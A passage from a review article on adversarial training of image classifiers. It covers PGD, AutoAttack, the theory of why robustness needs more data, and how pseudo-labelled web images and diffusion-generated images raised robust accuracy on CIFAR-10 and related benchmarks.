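# Generated Data in Adversarial Training: Why It Works for Images and Struggles with Tables

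## Adversarial training and why it needs so much data

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its prediction the same when an input is changed slightly and deliberately. Researchers developed it mainly on images. Apart from computing time, its main practical drawback is that a classifier needs far more examples to become robust than to become accurate. In recent years, much of this data has come from generative models, which learn from a set of examples and produce new ones that resemble them. Generated data has worked very well for images, but the results are patchy for tables (loan records, network traffic, patient histories), and it is hard to predict where generated rows will help.

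### Adversarial examples and threat models

In the usual illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda and changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, gave it. The pattern changed each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, which is too little for a person to see. GoogLeNet labelled the altered panda "gibbon", according to a caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

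An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number, such as a pixel value, by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n pixels shifts by ε in whichever direction favors the wrong class, the total shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the total therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random changes have less effect because they mostly cancel out.

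A classifier's robustness is defined relative to a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) writes the threat model as the set of all valid inputs z whose distance from the original x is at most ε. Most work on images uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 of them for training. The usual threat model for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. Robustness in this sense is narrow because it does not cover shifting or rotating a picture, which also fools state-of-the-art models, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) points out.

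### The training objective and the attack inside it

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make the average loss small, the loss L(θ, x, y) being a number that measures how badly the model predicts the label y from the input x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a worst case inside that average:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

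Here S is the set of changes that the threat model permits, and E is the average over examples. The inner problem is an attack, which finds the permitted change δ that most increases the loss on an example. The outer problem is training, which chooses parameters that keep the loss low despite that change. If the whole expression were close to zero, almost no permitted change could fool the model, whichever attack produced it.

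Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). The steps below use Mądry and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255.

1. Start from a random point within the limit, by adding to each pixel value some amount between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, it shows whether a higher value would raise or lower the loss.
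3. Keep only the sign of the gradient, and move every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that now lies more than 8 from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, until there have been seven rounds.

The altered image, still with its correct label, then replaces the original in an ordinary parameter update. Each update therefore requires seven extra gradient computations. The attack has to start again each time the image is used, because the model has changed since it last trained on that image.

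Adversarial training with PGD could fail in two ways. First, the attack might stop at a poor local maximum and miss much worse changes nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD 100,000 times around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. Second, an update computed at the worst point might not reduce the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that it will for smooth functions. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments. A one-step attack needs less computation, but at this strength, networks trained on it overfitted to its narrow range of examples and had no resistance to PGD.

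The same network that reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training reached 87.3% on unaltered images after adversarial training, and the adversarially trained version reached 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, which many later studies use in place of the original adversarial training loss. TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds a weighted penalty for how much the prediction changes under the worst permitted alteration.

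### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so a weak attack overstates any model's robustness. PGD itself can be weak. Croce and Hein traced its failures to a fixed step size and to the usual loss function. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. For one published defence, dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

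Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now the standard test for image classifiers. It combines two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of a different kind, one of which uses no gradients, and has no settings for the user to tune. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.

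*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on this test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 models from it for the 8/255 threat model. The most robust of these has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it still gets about a quarter of the test images wrong under attack. By comparison, ordinary training has nearly solved the benchmark for unaltered images, with the best classifiers getting 99.5% right.

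Training an ordinary network for longer usually does little harm to its test accuracy. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that prolonged adversarial training lowers robust accuracy on test data, an effect called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, robust test accuracy fell by 22.8 points.

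Stopping training early is a simple remedy for overfitting. It was enough to bring plain PGD training level with TRADES, whose advantage had looked like a real algorithmic advance. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of cropping, masking and blending the training images, but none of these did better than early stopping alone. Only a method that added unlabelled images did better, and although its results were erratic, they suggest that the problem is a shortage of data.

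### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already made that diagnosis in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Under attack, their adversarially trained network classified almost all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. To find out whether better algorithms could close such a gap, they studied a problem simple enough to solve mathematically.

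Each example is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The list is y·θ* plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, so the two classes form round clouds centred on θ* and −θ*. The learner is not given θ*, which has length √d, so a typical coordinate of it is about 1 in size. The noise level σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). At that level in high dimensions, any single coordinate of an example is mostly noise, and the class can be identified only by combining all the coordinates.

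For ordinary accuracy, one labelled example (x, y) is enough. A linear classifier with weights w = y·x has an error of at most 1% with high probability. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε, where ε is at most 1/4 but not vanishingly small, the same method needs y·x to be averaged over about ε²√d examples to bring the robust error down to 1%, where d is the number of coordinates. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm can do noticeably better on average than random guessing.

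A rough calculation shows where ε²√d comes from. On a fresh example, the margin for the correct class is about d, since each of the d coordinates contributes about 1. An attacker who pushes every coordinate against its weight reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. Weights taken from one example are mostly noise of size σ. These errors cancel one another on ordinary inputs, but the attacker makes them all add up, which reduces the margin by about ε·d·σ. With σ near d^(1/4), this reduction exceeds d once the dimension is large. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights to σ/√n, so the reduction falls below the margin when n passes ε²σ², which is ε²√d up to a constant.

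To prove that no algorithm can avoid this, consider what a learner can infer about θ* from n examples, which is an estimate and some remaining uncertainty. When n is small, the estimate is close to zero. If none of its coordinates exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract the estimate from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. Given the learner's information, the two classes then have the same distribution, so the learner can't tell them apart.

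What grows with dimension is thus the robust requirement alone. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 49 times as many numbers as one of 32 by 32. In this model it would take seven times as many examples to learn robustly at the same ε, and still only one to learn accurately. (The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so the ratios mean something and the absolute counts do not.)

The penalty depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues analyzed a second case where every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robustness. They tried rounding on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and it reduced the number of training images needed. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference. A third image set, SVHN, has more than 600,000 photographs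 of house numbers, enough to show where accuracy stops improving with more data. Clean accuracy reached its maximum there with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

It is less clear how far this applies beyond images. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on data and robustness and concluded that robust models need more samples, and more still as the number of features rises. It also noted that most of the experiments use only images and that the proofs assume very simple artificial distributions. The theory gives reason to expect that robust models for tables also need more data, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

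### What extra real images bought

To get more training data, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, drew on 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Most of its pictures don't belong to any of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier to recognise the ten and reject the rest, and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each class. An ordinary classifier then gave each of the 500,000 images a pseudo-label, which is a label assigned by a model instead of a person. They ran adversarial training on these images and the original CIFAR-10 images together.

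Robust accuracy under the strongest attack tested rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for the earlier TRADES model, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. These figures predate AutoAttack. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the additional images did not improve robustness without adversarial training.

The labels mattered surprisingly little. SVHN comes with 531,000 spare images that have true labels, so pseudo-labels could be compared directly with true ones at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 75.3% without the spare images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels on them and 86.4% with the true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), a concurrent study, reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement gained from the same number of labelled ones. This matters for later work with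 generated images, which often have no human label either.

The relevance of the additional images mattered more than their labels. Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 additional images gave about half the benefit of 500,000. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) repeated the exercise and found that increasing the number from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.83 points, while increasing it further to a million added nothing. As more images are taken from the collection, each new one is less likely to show any of the ten classes.

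*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) shows how much extra real data helped. The best CIFAR-10 model known at the time had 57.14% robust accuracy without extra real images and 65.87% with them. By then, however, the curators of 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of those extra images, had withdrawn the dataset because it contained offensive pictures. Most other problems never had a comparable supply of extra data.

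### Generators, tables and three separate questions

A generator can stand in for the missing collection. Three families account for most of the work.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that improve by training against each other. One turns random numbers into examples, and the other classifies examples as real or generated. GANs can produce very sharp images, but they sometimes generate only a few of the kinds of example found in the real data.

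A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns to compress each example into a short code and rebuild the example from that code. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple known distribution, so decoding a random code drawn from that distribution gives a new example. VAE images tend to be blurry.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise that has been added to real examples in many small steps. To generate a new example, they start with pure noise and remove it step by step. This is slow, but the samples are both realistic and varied, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still treats adversarial training on diffusion-generated images as the state-of-the-art method.

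All three also have versions for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns. Each row is a record, such as a loan application, and each column is a field with its own type and unit, like income in dollars, age in years, or employment status from a list of six options. A single limit like 8/255 makes sense for images because every number is a brightness on the same scale. The columns of a table have no common scale, and they may also have to satisfy rules that relate them to one another. A synthetic table is one that a generator has produced.

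People often ask whether generated data "work" for adversarial training, and they can mean three different things by it.

They may be asking whether generated data can replace extra real data. One way to test this is to compare training on the original set plus generated examples with training on the original set plus newly collected real ones. For the model above on CIFAR-10, training with generated data would need to reach 65.87% to match training with extra real data.

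They may instead be asking whether generated data can replace the original training set. In that case, the classifier is trained only on generated examples and compared with one trained only on the original examples, which scored 57.14% in the same setting. A hospital that is not allowed to share its patient records but could share a synthetic version needs an answer to this question and has little interest in the previous one.

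The most modest possibility is that adding generated data to the original set works better than using the original set alone, but generated data cannot fully replace real data of either kind. A gain of one point over 57.14% would be enough to show that generated data help.

Gowal and colleagues used a diffusion model to obtain favourable results on all three comparisons for CIFAR-10. Success on one comparison does not imply success on another, though, and studies of tables differ in which one they run. A generator can also produce a million examples as easily as fifty thousand, so generated data may do better in a comparison only because there is more of it, even if each example is less useful than a real one. Even a classifier trained only on generated records depends indirectly on real ones, because the generator was trained on them.

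## The view that generated images can replace extra real images

Pseudo-labelled web images raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.14% to 65.87%. Researchers who think generated images can do the same argue that, if the labels hardly matter, the web images must have helped mainly because they were numerous and similar to those in CIFAR-10. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 can produce any number of such images, whereas a web collection contains a limited number.

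One objection to this view is that the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so its samples contain no information about frogs that the photographs lack. Gowal and colleagues report that before 2021 most researchers expected the idea to fail for a related reason. They believed generated images were too uniform to train a classifier as well as the originals could.

Supporters of this view argue that adversarial training leaves much of the information in the original images unused. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone ended with robust accuracy nearly 60 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images. Such a network has largely memorised its training set. A generator trained on the same images may still have captured more general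 patterns, which the classifier can then learn from the generated samples.

### The recipe

Gowal and colleagues tested several generators and got their best results from a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), an early kind of diffusion model. The method has three steps.

1. Train two models on the 50,000 original images and nothing else. One is the generator. The other is an ordinary classifier, trained without any attack, which reached 95.68% clean accuracy.
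2. Draw images from the generator and give each one the label that the ordinary classifier predicts. This generator could not produce a chosen class on request, so Gowal and colleagues kept drawing until each of the ten classes had 100,000 images.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on a mixture of the original and the generated images.

The ordinary classifier can't resist attacks, but it doesn't need to, because it labels only unaltered images. Randomly drawn images are very unlikely to be adversarial examples.

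The third step changes the adversarial training objective to a weighted sum:

minimise over θ: α · E_real [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + (1 − α) · E_gen [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, f(x)) ]

E_real is the average over original images with their human labels y. E_gen is the average over generated images, and f(x) is the pseudo-label that the ordinary classifier gives to the unaltered image x. The mixing factor α sets the weight of the original images. At α = 1 the expression is the usual objective, and at α = 0 the classifier trains on generated images only. The attack is the same in both halves. (For the experiments, Gowal and colleagues used the TRADES loss in place of L.)

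The parameter α sets the fraction of original images in each batch, and the rest are generated. Wang and colleagues give an example with α = 0.3. They fix an epoch at 50,000 images regardless of how many generated images are available, so each epoch uses 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images. A batch of 512 then holds about 154 original and 358 generated images.

Over 400 epochs, the network trains on generated images 14 million times, counting repeats. With a stock of one million, each is used about 14 times. Each original image is used about 120 times, compared with 400 times without generated images. An epoch takes no longer to run, because its size stays the same.

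### The first results

The main test used WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network with 267 million parameters. Gowal and colleagues reached 63.58% robust accuracy with one million generated images. With 100 million generated images and five times as many epochs, they reached 66.10%, slightly above the 65.87% that the same architecture had reached with web images. A much smaller network, ResNet-18, reached 58.50% with the 100 million images, more than the larger network had reached with the original photographs alone.

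Gains like these could have come from testing with a weak attack, so Gowal and colleagues added another attack to AutoAttack. The result fell only from 66.11% to 66.10%. AutoAttack's gradient-free component also found no adversarial examples that the other components had missed, which suggests that misleading gradients had not inflated the result.

In 2021, generated images came closer to matching extra real images than to clearly beating them. The model trained with web images had better clean accuracy, at 91.10% against 88.74%. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) had also trained a model with extra real images in an earlier paper from the same group, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, and RobustBench lists that model's robust accuracy as 66.56%. With the same architecture and no extra real images, they reached 64.20% by combining a million generated images with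 CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. CutMix without generated images reached 60.07%, so better handling of the original photographs can also explain some of the improvement over 57.14%.

The more surprising result came from leaving the original photographs out of the final training step. With WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million parameters, Gowal and colleagues measured 54.44% after training on the 50,000 originals and 58.43% after training only on a million images from a diffusion model that had learned from those originals. Because there were twenty times as many generated images, the comparison doesn't show that each one is more useful than a photograph, but people would use a generator to produce images in large numbers. The best mixture of the two reached 60.73%.

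### What a better diffusion model added

Wang and colleagues kept the training procedure almost unchanged but replaced the images with ones generated by the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), published in 2022. EDM's images look the same to a person as those of the older DDPM, but they are closer to real images by the usual statistical measure.

They also used a class-conditional version of EDM, which takes the desired class as an input. An image generated for the class "truck" is labeled "truck", so no classifier is needed to label it. In a comparison using one million images, class conditioning raised robust accuracy from 62.45% to 63.35%.

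To build sets of up to a million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million, scored each one with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top-scoring fifth of every class. For larger sets, they kept every image they generated. They also used label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less than certain. This change did not involve the generator and added another 0.52 points.

WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.35% with one million of these images. Gowal and colleagues got the same network to 63.38% using 100 million DDPM images and five times as many epochs.

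Wang and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result by training WideResNet-70-16 for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. The model reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. The best model trained with web images reached 66.56% and 92.23%, so the model trained with generated images no longer had lower clean accuracy.

The advantage was larger on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images spread over 100 classes, or only 500 per class. The same architecture reached 30.03% robust accuracy with the original images, 36.88% with extra real images from the web, and 42.67% with 50 million generated images. Clean accuracy was 75.22% with the generated images, compared with 69.15% with the extra real ones.

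Generated images also helped on CIFAR-10 under another threat model, which limits the overall size of the alteration (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes) but lets single pixels change more. Under this threat model, the best model trained with extra real images had 82.32% robust accuracy, while Wang and colleagues reached 84.86% with generated images. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, generated images raised robust accuracy from 56.83% to 64.01%. Gains on ImageNet have been smaller.

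These comparisons do not hold everything else equal. The models trained with web images date from 2020 and 2021 and used far fewer additional images than the 50 million that Wang and colleagues generated. Still, the advantage supporters claim for generators is that they can make this many relevant images.

### How many images it takes, and what happens to overfitting

To find out how much the number of generated images matters, Wang and colleagues varied it while training WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. They measured AutoAttack accuracy at the epoch that scored best on a small held-out set of images, and again at the end of training.

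| Generated images | Best epoch (of 400) | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at last epoch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% | 0.00 |
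| 10 million | 396 | 64.19% | 64.28% | +0.09 |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% | −0.11 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 |

The first 500,000 images add more than eight points, and the next 49.5 million add less than two. Differences of about a tenth of a point mean little, since five repeated runs with one million images varied by about 0.12 points. Going from one million to five million images also changes both the number of images and how they were chosen, because Wang and colleagues selected images only for the smaller sets.

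The results at the end of the table are flat partly because of the length of training. At 35,000 generated images per epoch, 400 epochs use at most 14 million, so a network given 50 million never trained on most of them. The table therefore doesn't show that images beyond the first million are nearly worthless.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained for longer with 20 million generated images and a larger batch. Robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 65.66% after 800 and 67.14% after 1,600, then levelled off at 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%.

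Generated images make long training worthwhile because they remove robust overfitting. Without them, the network's robust accuracy peaks after 91 epochs and then falls by nine points. With more generated images, the peak comes later and the drop is smaller. At 500,000 images, the peak comes almost at the last epoch and there is no drop. Early stopping, previously the most dependable remedy for robust overfitting, then makes no real difference.

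The training figures fit this account. With more generated images, training accuracy falls and test accuracy rises, as one would expect of a network that can no longer memorise its examples. Wang and colleagues think the small network eventually lacked the capacity to use all the images, which is why they used the larger one for their record.

Real images have the same effect. Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared when they added 500,000 pseudo-labelled web images to CIFAR-10. About the same number of generated images had this effect, although the two studies used different training settings.

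Ending overfitting also makes weight averaging more effective. With this technique, researchers test a running average of the network's parameters instead of the latest version. At every training step, each averaged parameter becomes 99.5% of its previous value plus 0.5% of the current network's value. Averaging smooths out random differences between successive versions of the network, but it works poorly if each version is less robust than the one before. Rebuffi and colleagues showed that it helps most when robust accuracy holds steady during training. All the recipes described here use weight averaging.

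### The record since 2023

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how best to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more images. They trained networks of eight sizes on generated sets of up to 100 million images and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^p + B / D^q + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images. B and E depend on the quality of the images.

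With good images, the formula implies that N and D should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for roughly three times the parameters and three times the images. This favours generators, because they can keep tripling the number of images. By contrast, increasing the number of web images from 500,000 to a million had already added nothing.

By the same formula, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same amount of computation on a network with 79 million parameters and more images, and reached 71.59%. With a larger budget, a bigger WideResNet and 300 million different generated images, they reached 73.71%. (They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, for reasons that have more to do with the benchmark than with generated data.)

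Their record model trained on one original photograph for every seven generated images. Another trained only on generated images and still reached 71.7%, which would have been a record a year earlier.

Generated images have also changed which networks do best. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. It usually needs a lot of data, and it had been less robust than convolutional networks on datasets as small as CIFAR-10. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had generated. After 2,000 epochs, a model with 85 million parameters reached 71.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and one with 302 million reached 72.17%. After 10,000 epochs, the larger model reached 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy.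 On CIFAR-100, it reached 44.07% robust accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also varied the mix of generated and original images for the smaller transformer, using a 40-step PGD attack that is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with original images only, 73.56% with generated images only, and 73.77% with the best mixture, nine parts generated to one part original. The figure for original images only is probably too low, because they trained for 1,000 epochs without early stopping and robust overfitting would have had its full effect.

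The small difference between the other two is more informative. In 2021, adding the original photographs to a million generated images improved the result by 2.30 points. Here, with 50 million images from a better generator, adding them improved it by only 0.21. The networks and attacks differ, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the classifier now gets nearly everything it can use from the generated images.

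*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* describes a way to use a diffusion model's internal activations as well as its generated images. During training, a frozen diffusion model receives a slightly noisy copy of each image, and an extra loss term rewards the classifier for producing activations on the attacked image that are similar to the diffusion model's. Developers discard the diffusion model after training. With the smaller transformer and the same 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.03%. The method also worked without generated images, raising a WideResNet from 55.27% to 57.71%, so a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 evidently contains useful information that a classifier can learn from its activations as well as from its images.

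The table below sets the main CIFAR-10 results side by side. The first five all use WideResNet-70-16.

| Source | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering the Limits* (2020) | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* (2020) | Web images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | Web images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
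| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |

In April 2026, the 73.71% model still ranked first on RobustBench, which did not list the transformers of Wu and colleagues. The model with the leaderboard's highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, ranked second. This second model is the 73.71% model with an added operation, and its robust accuracy falls to 73.10% under an attack designed to get past that operation.

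All top ten CIFAR-10 models used generated images, either directly or through a network they were built on. The best model that used extra real images instead ranked eleventh. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' model was still first, and all of the top six used generated images in some way.

### What the recipe costs

Generating the images takes less computing time than training on them. Wang and colleagues needed 10.92 hours on four A100 graphics processors to produce five million CIFAR-10 images, so 50 million would take about 109 hours at that speed. Training WideResNet-70-16 took 9.93 minutes per epoch on eight A100s, or nearly two weeks for all 2,000 epochs. The totals are about 440 processor-hours for generation and 2,650 for training. Later groups can also skip the generation step, since Wang and colleagues released their images.

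The attack accounts for most of the computation in training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each update take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their record CIFAR-10 model, which only sorts thumbnail pictures into ten classes, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. By a standard rule of thumb, Llama 7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 4 × 10²², or at most forty times as many.

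The largest transformer also took a lot of computing power to train. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, 10,000 epochs would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's AI chips, and they acknowledge that few research groups could repeat the experiment.

All of this computation happens before the classifier goes into use, and afterwards the classifier runs as fast as any other network of its size. The main alternative use of diffusion models in this field is to clean each input before classifying it. According to Wang and colleagues, that takes tens of times the usual computation for every prediction.

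## The view that generated images extend real data but cannot replace them

The generators behind the CIFAR-10 records learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifiers they helped to train. On a more cautious view, this limits what generated images can do. They can help a classifier learn more from those photographs, sometimes raising its score by ten points or more, but only new photographs can supply what the originals lack. People who take this view expect generated images to work best on small benchmarks whose test images closely resemble the training images, and to fall short of real images elsewhere.

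### What a generator can add

The case for a limit rests on the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let W be the true distribution of images, S a training set drawn from it, and G the images from a generator trained only on S. Once S is fixed, G depends on nothing except the generator's design and some random numbers. If I(W; S) is the information that S carries about W, it follows that

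I(W; S, G) = I(W; S) and I(W; G) ≤ I(W; S)

The equality means that anyone who already has the training set learns nothing more about the world from the generated images. The inequality means that someone with only the generated images knows no more about the world than someone with the training set, and usually knows less.

The Gaussian problem that Schmidt and colleagues analysed illustrates the limit. Averaging n labelled examples estimates the centre of a class with an error of σ/√n in each coordinate. A generator fitted to those examples centres its samples on that estimate, so averaging m of them gives an error of σ·√(1/n + 1/m), which never drops below σ/√n however large m is. With 100 real examples, the error is 0.1σ. Adding 900 real examples would cut it to about 0.03σ, but averaging 900 generated ones alone gives 0.105σ. If robustness requires an error of 0.05σ, no number of generated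 examples will achieve it.

That learner, though, was already making perfect use of its examples. The proof doesn't limit what a learner could gain if it uses its training set badly, as a large network does when it memorises 50,000 photographs. Gowal and colleagues said they aimed to make greater use of the information in the original set. In one experiment, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each class and sampled a million images from the ten distributions. The samples were extremely blurry and can't have contained anything about the world that the photographs lacked, but adding them to the training set still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

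The generator's design is the other possible source of help. A convolutional network is built on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. This is largely true of photographs, and the network doesn't have to learn it from the 50,000 examples. A classifier without that assumption could learn it from the generated images. This may partly explain why vision transformers, which lack it, did so well on CIFAR-10 once they had 50 million images from a largely convolutional diffusion model, but no experiment has isolated the effect.

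The mathematics therefore can't determine whether a given classifier lacks information or uses it inefficiently. On CIFAR-10, inefficient use seems to have been the bigger problem, because generated images eventually worked better than half a million web photographs. A more direct test is to keep the classifier the same and change the generator's training data.

### Giving the generator more photographs

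Wang and colleagues ran such a test on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small training pictures from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained one diffusion model on TinyImageNet alone. For comparison, they generated pictures of the same 200 classes with a released model of the same kind, trained on all of ImageNet. Every classifier below is a WideResNet-28-10, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255.

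| Study | Generator learned from | Originals in each batch | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | No generator | 100% | 512 | 400 | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| Wang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 40% | 512 | 400 | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| Gowal and colleagues | ImageNet | 30% | 1,024 | 800 | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | 20% | 512 | 400 | 65.19% | 31.30% |

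A million images from the TinyImageNet generator added 1.84 points of robust accuracy, while a million from the ImageNet generator added 9.74. The baseline comes from another group's experiment, and the two classifiers Wang and colleagues trained used different proportions of original images, but neither difference seems large enough to explain an eight-point gap. The older ImageNet generator that Gowal and colleagues used also outperformed the newer one trained only on TinyImageNet, though with twice as many training epochs.

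This is the best single piece of evidence for the cautious view. The ImageNet generator had learned from more than ten times as many photographs, including many more of the 200 classes. Its samples conveyed some of what it had learned to the classifier, which in effect gave the classifier extra real data.

It is less clear that 100,000 pictures were too few. CIFAR-100 also has 500 training images per class, and a million generated images from a model trained only on that dataset raised a larger network's robust accuracy from 30.03% to 38.69%. TinyImageNet pictures have four times as many pixels, so they are harder to generate. Wang and colleagues' own TinyImageNet model may have been a worse generator than the released ImageNet one, in which case some of the eight points reflect how well it was trained rather than the information in its training data.

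### ImageNet and the use of pretrained weights

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, write that earlier attempts to add generated images brought limited improvements. In their own experiments, the loss oscillated during training and the network then overfitted, so the training methods may partly explain those limited improvements.

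*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports substantial gains. With four million images from a recent diffusion model, robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 rose from 49.40% to 54.34% for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and from 51.62% to 54.88% for a vision transformer. Clean accuracy also rose, by 2.5 points for ConvNeXt-B and about one point for the transformer.

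Both networks, however, started with weights from DINOv3, a model that Meta trained on well over a billion unlabelled web images. They started with these weights whether or not their training included generated images, so the weights can't explain the whole 4.94-point gain for ConvNeXt-B. But they make it hard to compare that gain with the gains on CIFAR-10, where the networks started from scratch.

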